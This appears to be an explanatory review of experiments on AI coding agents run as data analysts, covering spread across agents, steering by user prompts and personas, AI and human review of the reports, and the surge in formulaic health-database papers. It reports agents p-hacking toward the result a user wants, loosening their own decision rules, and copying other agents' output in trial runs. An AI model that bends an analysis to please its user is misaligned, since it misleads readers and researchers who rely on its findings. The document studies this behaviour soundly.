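Wang and Sreedhara's team wrote to all 150 studies' authors. About half replied, and 26 either helpfully clarified their methods or accepted the team's assumptions. The team found that it could closely reproduce even a flawed study, including its flaws, if the paper described it clearly.

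*Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023) examined only the selection of patients. Nine teams of highly qualified researchers tried to rebuild the population of one published study. All had the same clinical codes and software, so they could differ only in how they turned the paper's criteria into logic. According to the abstract quoted in *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023), teams fully matched the reference version on an average of 4 of the 10 criteria, and every team departed from it at least four times. Their populations ranged from a third of the reference size to ten times that size. These differences arise before anyone fits a statistical model, and adjusting for confounders later does not remove them.

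Sharing the original code makes analysts' results more consistent, but some differences remain. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences. Among teams with the original code, 95.7% of results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, compared with 89.3% among teams with only a written description. Fewer results matched the original to the second decimal place, 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without it. The causes of the differences included mistakes and variations in procedure.

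### 150 AI analysts on one dataset

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the finance study with AI agents in place of people. It used 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each of six hypotheses, each agent had to choose a measure and estimate its average change per year, then write a report. The agents worked in sealed containers because some had copied others' output in trial runs without them. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study had used 343 researchers and about 27 years of work.

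The table gives the median estimate for each hypothesis and the width of the middle half of the estimates, both in percent per year. It also shows the choice that explained most of the variation between agents.

| What the agents measured | Median | Width of the middle half | Most influential choice | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
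| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit on a trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

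Trading volume shows how one choice can decide the answer. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both answers can be correct, because when share prices rise, the dollar value traded can grow even if fewer shares change hands. Analysts of health databases face similar choices, such as whether to count all strokes or only each patient's first.

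The choice between absolute and signed values also changed the direction of the result. In an efficient market, one price change doesn't help predict the next, so the correlation between successive changes is near zero. If that correlation moves from −0.02 to −0.05, its signed value falls but its absolute value rises. Agents that measured efficiency by this correlation found a median change of +1.6% a year with absolute values and −0.6% with signed ones.

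A single choice explained 95% of the variance for trading volume, the highest figure in the table, but for half of the hypotheses no single choice explained more than about a fifth. Still, the AI agents' disagreement was easier to trace to specific choices than the human teams' disagreement about immigration. This matters because a protocol can settle a choice that somebody has named, such as whether to measure volume in dollars or shares, but not hundreds of small ones that nobody noticed making.

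The agents used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight trend line, while 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao think their instructions to the agents, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged this. Methods also differed between models. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used the correlation between successive price changes, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents built on OpenAI's models. These agreed almost exactly with the Claude agents on the quoted spread, at −6.2% a year, but 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The method a user gets therefore depends partly on which company's model they use.

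Two AI reviewers then rated and criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. This made almost no difference to the spread of their estimates. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the width of the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. An earlier version of the paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), reports that feedback cut the spread among human teams by 47%. But that figure covers all four stages of the human study, in which teams read the best papers as well as receiving written criticism, so it isn't a fair comparison with AI review alone.

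The agents did converge after reading the five top-rated reports. Among agents using the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, and the results on the volume question support this explanation. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved mostly in one direction.

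Other experiments also find disagreement, although they differ on how much. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents running on four AI models a hypothesis and a dataset, and let them choose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the spread of results was comparable to that of human many-analyst studies and shifted with the AI model and the persona in the prompt, yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods. About a third of 1,120 analytic choices recovered from the agents' work did not fit the list Bertran's team had prepared, and one such choice changed a conclusion. Naming the influential choices in advance may therefore be harder than the trading volume example suggests. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), by Cui and Alexander, reports differences even between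 runs with identical settings, but it tested only one task and the models could not correct their code.

### People and GPT-5.2 on the same finance questions

Gao and Xiao's agents and the human teams analysed different markets, which makes their results harder to compare. Huang and colleagues, who include an organiser of the original human study, avoided this problem by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 test the original six hypotheses on the original data 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. The table compares the spreads, in percentage points per year.

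| Hypothesis | Middle half, people | Middle half, AI | Middle 80%, people | Middle 80%, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realised spread | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of trading | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

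The middle 80% of estimates was narrower for AI than for humans on five of the six hypotheses, but the middle half was narrower on only three, so the AI runs mainly produced fewer extreme estimates. The exception was the use of market orders (orders to trade at once at the best available price). This should have been one of the easiest questions, because the data mark such orders directly, yet a tenth of the AI runs reported a rise of 120% a year or more. These values disappeared when Huang and colleagues recalculated every estimate from the analytic choices they had recorded for each run, so the values probably came from something in the code that the recorded choices don't cover.

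The model's recorded choices varied little between runs. In the runs on market efficiency, it never removed outliers, which 34% of the human teams did, and it never dropped the hours around the market's opening and closing, which 24% of them did. All 158 runs fitted a trend line, compared with 36% of the human teams. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. The AI medians also differed from the human medians on the harder questions, and the differences barely changed when the comparison included only the eight best human teams.

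Huang and colleagues call these gaps "AI errors", meaning departures from what people do, without saying which side is right. In one case the AI was probably right. Some human teams averaged the daily relative changes and compounded the result over a year, which biases the estimate strongly downwards. The AI runs avoided this bias by always fitting a trend line. Much of the extra spread among the human teams therefore came from a poor method, and a narrower range of methods can be an improvement.

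### Repeating one clinical analysis 27 times

Patient records call for different choices, and Wu and colleagues' test on eye clinic data is the closest to health research of these experiments. They had a published analysis for comparison and ran their AI agent in 27 separate sessions, three for each combination of mode and level of instruction. In nine sessions the agent only proposed research questions, and in the other 18 it also analysed the data.

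Simple summaries agreed almost perfectly. Across 17 completed runs, the median time for patients to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years. More complicated estimates were less stable. The published analysis found that for every five more letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start, the rate of reaching good vision was 1.43 times as high (a hazard ratio of 1.43). Wu's team gave nine runs a detailed plan for this analysis. Of the eight that finished, four gave a hazard ratio of about 1.43 and four gave between 1.22 and 1.26. The agent kept adding the number of injections as a variable, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why.

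Some apparent disagreements were harmless. In several runs the agent reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 because it calculated the effect of one letter instead of five. The published hazard ratio for five letters, 1.44, is 1.075 to the fifth power, so the two results agree. The same runs also lost the 184 cases at the cohort boundary, but this hardly changed the estimate.

Other errors would mislead a reader. In one run, the agent cut the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949, which made the model seem better at ranking patients by inflating a measure of that ability from 0.749 to 0.867. In the same run, it found that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the published result, and wrote a confident explanation of the paradox. In another run, it reported that one drug was better at restoring good vision, although the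 published analysis had found no difference. Reviewers rated 8 of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and rated the summaries from these two runs the worst.

The two best plans led to some of the worst analyses, including one whose code crashed, while the vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of patients. Three runs per condition are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a reader can't judge an AI analysis by reading its plan.

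Wu's team also found faults in the published analysis used as the standard. It ignored that some records came from the same patient, and some of its variables violated an assumption of the model. The agent made the same omissions and checked for neither problem until the researchers told it to run diagnostics, which it then did in 17 of 18 runs. Matching the published number was therefore an imperfect test of whether the agent was right.

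### What agreement is worth

Repeating an AI analysis is easy, so a careful user might run it several times and trust the most common answer. This helps with random slips, such as the run with too many intervals, but not with errors the model makes consistently. A user who ran Wu's chat and code versions six times from the general instructions would have got the same wrong number of patients every time, and so would have had no reason to doubt it.

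Averaging the answers has the same weakness. Suppose that analysts' choices typically push the logarithm of a hazard ratio off by 0.10. If 20 human teams make independent errors of that size, their average is typically off by about 0.02. If 20 runs of one model share a single error of 0.10 and differ from one another by only 0.02, their average is still off by 0.10, even though they agree more closely than the human teams. Real human teams aren't independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks and their data lack the same variables. But 164 finance teams were spread over many more methods than 158 runs of GPT-5.2.

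Using models from several companies should help, because their habits differ. Newer models still disagree. When Gao and Xiao later had models from Anthropic and OpenAI judge which analytic options were valid for ten published papers, the two models agreed on 221 of the 334 options that both considered. Disagreement is useful because it points to choices that a person should examine. It doesn't show which model is right, and sometimes both are, as in the dollars and shares example.

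The sizes of these spreads probably don't carry over to medicine. An exchange records every trade, and the finance hypotheses were only about whether something had changed over time, so nobody had to decide who counts as ill, when treatment began or which differences between patients to adjust for. Nine expert teams couldn't agree on who counts as ill even with identical codes and software, so AI analysts may well differ more on patient records than on market data. A more precise question could make them differ less. Wu's agents selected the right patients in most runs once the plan spelled out the boundaries.

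The spread also matters because someone can run an analysis repeatedly and report only one of the results. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, a typical agent cost about $3 to run, and 60 of the 150 agents found that trading volume had fallen. Someone who wanted that answer and picked agents at random would have needed two and a half tries on average, for about $8, and the result would have been statistically significant.

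## Will an AI analyst produce the result its user wants?

AI analysts often favour the result their user wants, but how much depends on the request and the model. In one experiment, Anthropic's coding agent judged a hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs after a neutral request, and in 18 of 20 after the user asked for supporting results. For OpenAI's agent, the count rose only from 3 to 5. In another experiment, the prompt described the analyst's opinion without asking for anything improper, and the estimates the agents chose to report still moved towards that opinion.

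*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates two ways an analyst can fail. An analyst may lack ability and choose a poor method or skip a necessary check, as Wu's agent did when it miscounted the eye patients. Or an analyst may be able to find the right answer but reach a different one under pressure. More capable models should make fewer errors of the first kind, but they won't necessarily be any better at resisting a user's wishes.

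Many researchers could already apply such pressure. Of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

### Asking outright for significance

In 2026, Asher and colleagues gave coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI the data behind four published studies that had found little or no effect. Across 640 separate sessions, they varied how they framed the research in the prompt and how hard they pushed for a significant result.

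Under plain pressure, the agents mostly returned estimates close to the published ones, and they refused when the user asked directly for significance. When the user reworded the request, the agents searched through specifications and reported inflated estimates. Observational studies were easier to distort than randomised experiments, probably because a randomised experiment has an obvious default analysis, comparing the groups, while an observational study requires someone to decide what to adjust for.

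Four studies are a small sample. Their results were public, so the models may have known the expected answers, which would make them look more resistant than they are on a new question. Asher's team started from null results, so they could test whether agents invent effects but not how agents treat a question that nobody has answered.

### Five instructions for the same hypothesis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu compared a wider range of instructions in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran agents on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3) and gave them three hypotheses to test. The first was the football question about red cards and skin colour. The second was whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial. The third was whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more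 national television news, using American election surveys.

Each agent received one of five personas, which described the attitude it should adopt. The neutral persona called for rigorous work. The sceptical one suspected the hypothesis was false, and the favourable one was already convinced it was true. The other two told the agent to look for specifications that support the hypothesis, and the stronger of them openly encouraged p-hacking. The researchers also fixed the quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree just because they measured different things.

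An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and rejected runs with invalid methods or invented results. The table shows the percentage of runs it rejected.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Seeks support | Strongly seeks support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
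| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. (*ForkSCOPE* gives a pass rate of 86% for this experiment, but that figure seems to come from the study by Miao and colleagues described below.) Among the analyses that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis was higher under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial.

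The agents reached these results through ordinary technical choices. On the election surveys, sceptical agents mostly used survey weights, while agents seeking support preferred simpler models without them. Weights make the sample resemble the population and tend to widen the uncertainty. On the programming data, agents seeking support were much more likely to remove unusually long or short task times. On the football data, sceptical agents often allowed for the same player appearing in many records. Ignoring that repetition treats the records as independent evidence and makes the result look more certain than it is.

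The audit made steering harder but did not prevent it. A user with the strongest persona needed about 2.3 runs to get one that passed, compared with 1.3 for a neutral user. The audit rejected some runs for reasons unrelated to cheating, since the Qwen models often cut their reports short or confused one variable with another. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models, although Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from the analysts.

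The 34- and 66-point differences are between the two extremes, so they describe what a determined user can get rather than what an honest one risks. The favourable persona, which only stated a belief, failed the audit no more often than the neutral one. The ranking of the datasets is harder to reconcile with Asher's result, because the largest swing came from a randomised trial and the smallest from an observational survey. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one experiment measured the size of the estimate and the other measured the final verdict. But random assignment clearly doesn't stop an analyst from dropping inconvenient task times.

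### An opinion in the prompt

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou interpret those two experiments as showing that explicit prompting can inflate estimates, while a directional framing shifts them only modestly. Their own experiment suggests that a stated opinion can be enough to inflate estimates.

Miao's team chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Data for the coffee question came from NHANES. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph paraphrasing a position that real researchers hold. They also gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and asked none for a particular result.

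Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. Twenty agents per persona on four questions produced 160 reports. The published comparisons use the 137 that passed a review by another AI model.

Opposing personas led to different results on all four questions. The immigration question allows a comparison with people, because 42 of the teams in Breznau's study had stated their views on immigration. On average, pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Opposing AI personas differed by 2.0 points, about 72% of the human gap.

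The two AI groups differed far more than the two human groups in the statistical strength of their results. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a z-score beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual threshold. The average z-scores of the two AI groups differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the two human groups. A reader would see two sets of AI analyses that reach contradictory results, each with strong statistical support.

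Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, making any reported effect a false finding. The opposing personas still produced a gap of 0.008, which was far too consistent to be due to chance. This was 40% as large as the gap in the real data, which suggests that the agents could shift their results further when the data held real patterns, including confounded ones.

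### How the gap grows

The agents logged everything, so Miao's team could see when the bias entered. After the first round, the two personas had nearly identical average results on every question. The gap widened over later rounds, and again when each agent picked its final model.

One pair of agents shows how this happened. Both fitted a simple regression that pooled all countries and found that more immigration was associated with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona recorded the negative estimates as a consistent finding. The agent with the pro-immigration persona attributed them to differences between countries and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. A competent economist could have responded either way. But the opinion in the prompt determined whether the agent questioned the estimates, and a sceptical reader would want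 equal scrutiny whether or not the results were welcome.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Among the 4,392 logged specifications that passed review, those that used the number of immigrants living in a country usually gave negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving usually gave positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Agents could see each result before choosing the next model, so they didn't need to know in advance which measure would help them.

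This mechanism resembles slow p-hacking. The first reasonable analysis may be nearly unbiased, but letting the agent keep exploring gives the opinion more chances to influence the result. Each complete search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The gap remained when the quantity to estimate was fixed in advance, and also when OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 replaced Claude. Fa and Culjak told their agents to reach opposite answers, but Miao gave agents only a paragraph of opinion, which is closer to what an honest researcher might type while explaining a project.

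### Would a reviewer notice?

Reviewers judged most of the reports acceptable. The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of 160 (86%), with similar rates for the two sides of each question. Miao's team then had people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field review 40 randomly chosen analyses. Three of them judged each one independently, without knowing that an AI had produced it or which persona the AI had been given. At least two of the three found no major error in 31 of the 40 (78%).

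Each reviewer saw a structured summary of the outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical model, about as much detail as a typical publication gives. The reviewers judged whether any error was serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. An analysis could pass this test and still be the most extreme of 100 that the agent had tried, because the summary didn't mention the other 99. Bertran's auditor read whole transcripts and rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent sought support. Those runs also had worse instructions, which confounds the comparison, but access to the transcripts probably made a difference.

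The reviewers didn't agree much with one another either. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. A reviewer who passed 86% of the analyses at random would also have matched that majority about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues use a different measure of agreement, which suits data where most items pass, and call the match moderate. They conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The figures fit equally well with another explanation, that reviewers working from a summary can't reliably tell a sound analysis from a flawed one.

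Miao's team proposes a measure, the m-value, that shows where each reported result falls in the full spread of results agents would produce from the same data.

### The same estimates with a different conclusion

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested the same immigration hypothesis on the same survey data but found a different pattern. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both at the highest effort setting, and ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second described the analyst as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

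The researchers read each run's written conclusion and recorded whether it declared the hypothesis supported.

| Prompt | Claude Code, runs declaring support | Codex, runs declaring support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select fitting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no clear effect. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 5 runs would still occur about 40% of the time. The average estimates also barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Both agents changed their methods, with Claude Code including more countries, for example, and Codex building more elaborate models, but these changes didn't shift the overall answer.

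Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 90% of runs, up from 10%, when it was told to select results that fit. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference within the range of chance. About three-quarters of the estimates in those runs still did not support the hypothesis.

Alizadeh and colleagues traced this to the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated such a rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Ten of the conclusions quoted the rule. With the instruction to select, 8 plans stated a rule and only 2 conclusions quoted one. Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule. It loosened a rule it had stated in only three runs, in one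 of them by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support.

Human researchers' conclusions also don't always match their results. In Breznau's study, the share of a team's test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The abstract of Yan and colleagues' cholesterol paper overstated the paper's results. Someone who reads only such an abstract will be misled even if every table in the paper is correct.

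Codex mostly resisted the instruction, with verdicts rising from 3 to 5, but the instruction may still have had some effect. The share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive, contrary to the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of specifications. But steering would produce such a drop, though with 20 runs it could also be chance.

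### Why a stated belief mattered in one experiment and not the other

Two experiments tested whether a stated opinion changes an AI agent's results on the same question and largely the same data, and only one found an effect. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what they measured. Miao's team compared the single model that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh's team averaged every model that a run produced, a mean of 53 estimates per run for Claude Code. If an agent runs 50 models whose estimates average −0.008 and then highlights one of −0.03, Alizadeh's team would count −0.008 and Miao's team would count −0.03. On all four of Miao's questions, the model that agents chose to report was closer to the persona's opinion than the average model of the last round.

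The studies also differed in that Miao's team compared two opposing opinions, while Alizadeh's team compared one opinion with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller gap. Even among the human teams, moving from neutral to anti-immigration views shifted the average estimate by only 0.012 standard deviations. An effect of that size would be hard to detect with twenty runs.

Miao's design required agents to complete ten rounds of exploration and look at results between rounds. Alizadeh's agents decided how much to explore, and some Codex runs stopped after fitting two models. The teams also used different AI models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and may be less suggestible when they estimate effects. But neither team ran the other's design on its own AI models, so it is unknown how much of the difference in results is due to the AI model.

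Even after these allowances, Miao's and Alizadeh's findings disagree. Miao's agents diverged while exploring, before they chose anything to report. In Alizadeh's experiment, the stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their average result, and the changes didn't follow the choices that separated anti-immigration teams from neutral ones. Users who only mention what they expect may therefore face a modest risk or almost none, depending on how long the agent searches and whether they read all its estimates or only the one it picks. The evidence is firmer for users who ask for support. Such requests changed verdicts in Bertran's experiment, and did so almost completely for one of Alizadeh's two agents.

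These experiments don't cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since. The results so far give little reason to assume that newer models are safer. Opus 4.7, the model whose verdicts went to 90%, was among the newest tested.

### What a compliant analyst does to the false share

Ioannidis's formula can give a rough estimate of false findings from these verdicts, because they suggest a value for its bias term, u. If the immigration hypothesis is false, Claude Code wrongly declared support in 10% of neutral runs and 90% of steered ones, so the instruction converted about 89% of the runs that would otherwise have reported no support. The same calculation gives a u of about 12% for Codex.

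When the odds that a hypothesis is true are 1 to 4 and power is 80%, a u of 0.12 lowers the share of findings that are true from 80% to 56%. A u of 0.89 lowers it to 21%. Since 20% of the hypotheses were true to begin with, a finding from such an analyst is almost no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

Most users presumably don't ask for a particular result. If one analysis in ten came from a user who did, and who used an agent as compliant as Claude Code, average bias would be about 0.09 and the share of true findings would fall from 80% to 60%. These figures come from 20 runs per condition for a single hypothesis, so they only illustrate the possible scale of the problem. They also assume that these users would otherwise have reported honestly. A researcher who already p-hacked by hand adds little bias by asking an agent to do it, though the agent lets that researcher publish more.

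### Papers that no user steered

Agents with no user hoping for a particular result would give a useful comparison. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, has produced the largest collection of papers by such agents. Its agents find a policy question, download public data, estimate an effect and write the paper with no human guidance. According to *Project APE* (2026), a summary of the lab's own description, Claude Opus 4.6 runs the whole process, and 11 models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts, check code and judge the papers.

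Zampa (2026) reports in *Following the Crowd* that the project had generated 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares them one-on-one with each other and with published articles from leading economics journals. The project converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. The 41 human papers averaged 1743, and the 981 AI papers that had been compared at least once averaged 1263. On the usual Elo scale, a typical human paper would win about 94% of its comparisons with a typical AI paper.

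This rating is a weak guide to whether a paper's findings are true. The human papers came from top journals, so the contest doesn't show how AI papers compare with average human work, and the judge is a language model with its own preferences. Zampa found that AI papers scored higher when their abstracts resembled a large body of existing economics research. Either the agents do better work on familiar topics or the judge prefers those topics. Zampa favours the first explanation because the human papers showed no such pattern, but there were only 41 of them, so the comparison is weak.

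The agents still have to satisfy the project's instructions and several rounds of AI review. The tournament judge should reward a credible design even when it finds no effect, and mark down papers that fail their own checks. That removes part of the incentive that fills human journals with significant results. But the judge should also reward questions that challenge conventional wisdom, and surprising claims are less likely to be true.

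The economist Scott Cunningham examined whether these agents p-hack. According to the post quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Do AI Agents Writing Full Manuscripts at the Social Catalyst Lab P-Hack*, Cunningham used Claude Code to extract 651 of the papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. The main aim was to learn what rhetoric the agents consider right for presenting policy findings to people, so the exercise is more informative about how the papers persuade than about whether their estimates are correct. When one language model assesses papers written by another, habits the two share may also go unnoticed.

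The collection allows better tests than published human research does. The lab releases its failures and intermediate versions along with the finished papers. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, each paper comes with its data and code, and time stamps show that the agents committed their research plans before the analysis. Outsiders could count how often papers depart from their plans and check whether the departures tend to turn insignificant results into significant ones. They can't rerun the system that wrote the papers, because the public files leave out the agent's code. The papers also concern economic policy, so their error rate would not transfer directly to health records. According to the catalogue entry *Project APE*, the project's creators warn against using the papers to make policy.

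## Are false findings from health databases already multiplying in journals?

The number of false findings has almost certainly risen, because journals now publish several times as many papers from some health databases as they did in 2022. It is unknown whether a larger share of the findings is false. Researchers have counted the papers, measured how formulaic their titles are and corrected some of their p-values, but nobody appears to have checked a random sample of the findings against independent data. It is also unclear how much of the growth in papers AI caused.

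### 341 papers on one survey

Suchak and colleagues searched two scientific literature indexes for papers whose titles contained "NHANES", either "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition, like the invented study of a blood marker and depression. That left 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. The count averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in just over nine months of 2024.

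This narrow search probably missed many similar papers. In PubMed, the main index of medical research, the number of papers of any kind that mention NHANES rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024.

Most of the 341 papers used the same odds-ratio method, so an author with working code could start another paper just by changing a variable. Together, the papers covered 169 predictors and 138 health conditions. Some variables served as both predictor and outcome. One paper linked C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, to gum disease, and another treated a high level of it as the outcome of unhealthy habits. One research group submitted two papers on the same body shape index to different journals at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both were accepted.

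Because the papers were spread across 147 journals, few editors could have seen the pattern from their own submissions. Three publishing families, Frontiers, BioMed Central and Springer, accounted for just over half of the papers.

### Why correcting across separate papers is disputed

In the correction that left 13 of the 28 depression results significant, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure compared each p-value, ranked from the smallest up, with a threshold:

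threshold = 0.05 × (rank / number of tests) / 3.93

The 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, and it keeps the procedure valid however the tests overlap. The link between inflammatory bowel disease and depression ranked 13th, with a p-value of 0.002, well below its threshold of 0.0059. Muscle mass and a waist measure, both with p-values of 0.008, ranked 14th and 15th and narrowly missed even the higher of their two thresholds, 0.0068.

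The more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves out the 3.93 and assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. It would have kept all 28 results, because its threshold at rank 28 is 0.05 and every published p-value was below 0.05. A list that contains only results significant at 0.05 will always pass this procedure, which works properly only when the nonsignificant results are included.

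If researchers had also run 72 tests of depression with insignificant results and left them unpublished, for a total of 100, the stricter procedure would keep 12 results and the common one 13. Suchak's figure therefore looks reasonable if a moderate number of tests went unpublished.

The harder dispute is over which tests to correct for together. Statisticians would expect a team that tests 28 predictors of depression to correct for all 28. If 28 teams test one predictor each, no team has to correct for anything, although readers face the same 28 results. But correcting across papers also has odd consequences. The oldest paper on the list, a 2014 study of poor dental health, did not become weaker evidence because other people tested cholesterol and vitamin D ten years later. Suchak and colleagues also accept that a study confirming a link first found in other data may need no correction.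 They apply the procedure to show the size of the problem, and they do not say which of the papers are wrong.

The choice of survey years is just as hard to interpret. The median paper in the whole collection used four years of data, or two rounds of the survey, though far more was usually available. In the case study of one inflammation index, a paper on obesity used 2011–2018 although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Authors who gave no reason may have tried other ranges and kept the one that produced a finding, or may have copied the years from an earlier paper. The choice looks fairly innocent in two of the 14 papers in that case study, which used everything available up to 2018 and left out only the round that the pandemic cut short.

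### Nine databases above their trend

Other databases show the same growth. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, to count papers that named any of 36 health and biomedical data sources in the title or abstract. From the 2014–2022 counts, they forecast how many papers would name each source in 2023–2025, then looked for sources whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% interval. Five sources had too few papers or too short a history for this test.

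Nine sources exceeded the forecast interval. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022. The forecast already included growth to about 11,400, so the excess was 11,577 papers, or about half of the nine sources' 2025 total.

| Database | What it holds | Who can use it | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | Anyone | 17.4 |
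| TriNetX | Pooled hospital records | Staff of institutions with a licence | 8.0 |
| FDA side-effect reports | Voluntary reports about drugs | Anyone | 5.6 |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data on Finns | Applicants; summary results are open | 5.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Modelled estimates of illness and death by country | Anyone | 3.2 |
| CHARLS | Survey of older adults in China | Applicants | 2.9 |
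| NHANES | US health survey | Anyone | 2.4 |
| UK Biobank | Health and genetic data on British volunteers | Applicants; summary results are open | 2.3 |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | Users with credentials | 2.3 |

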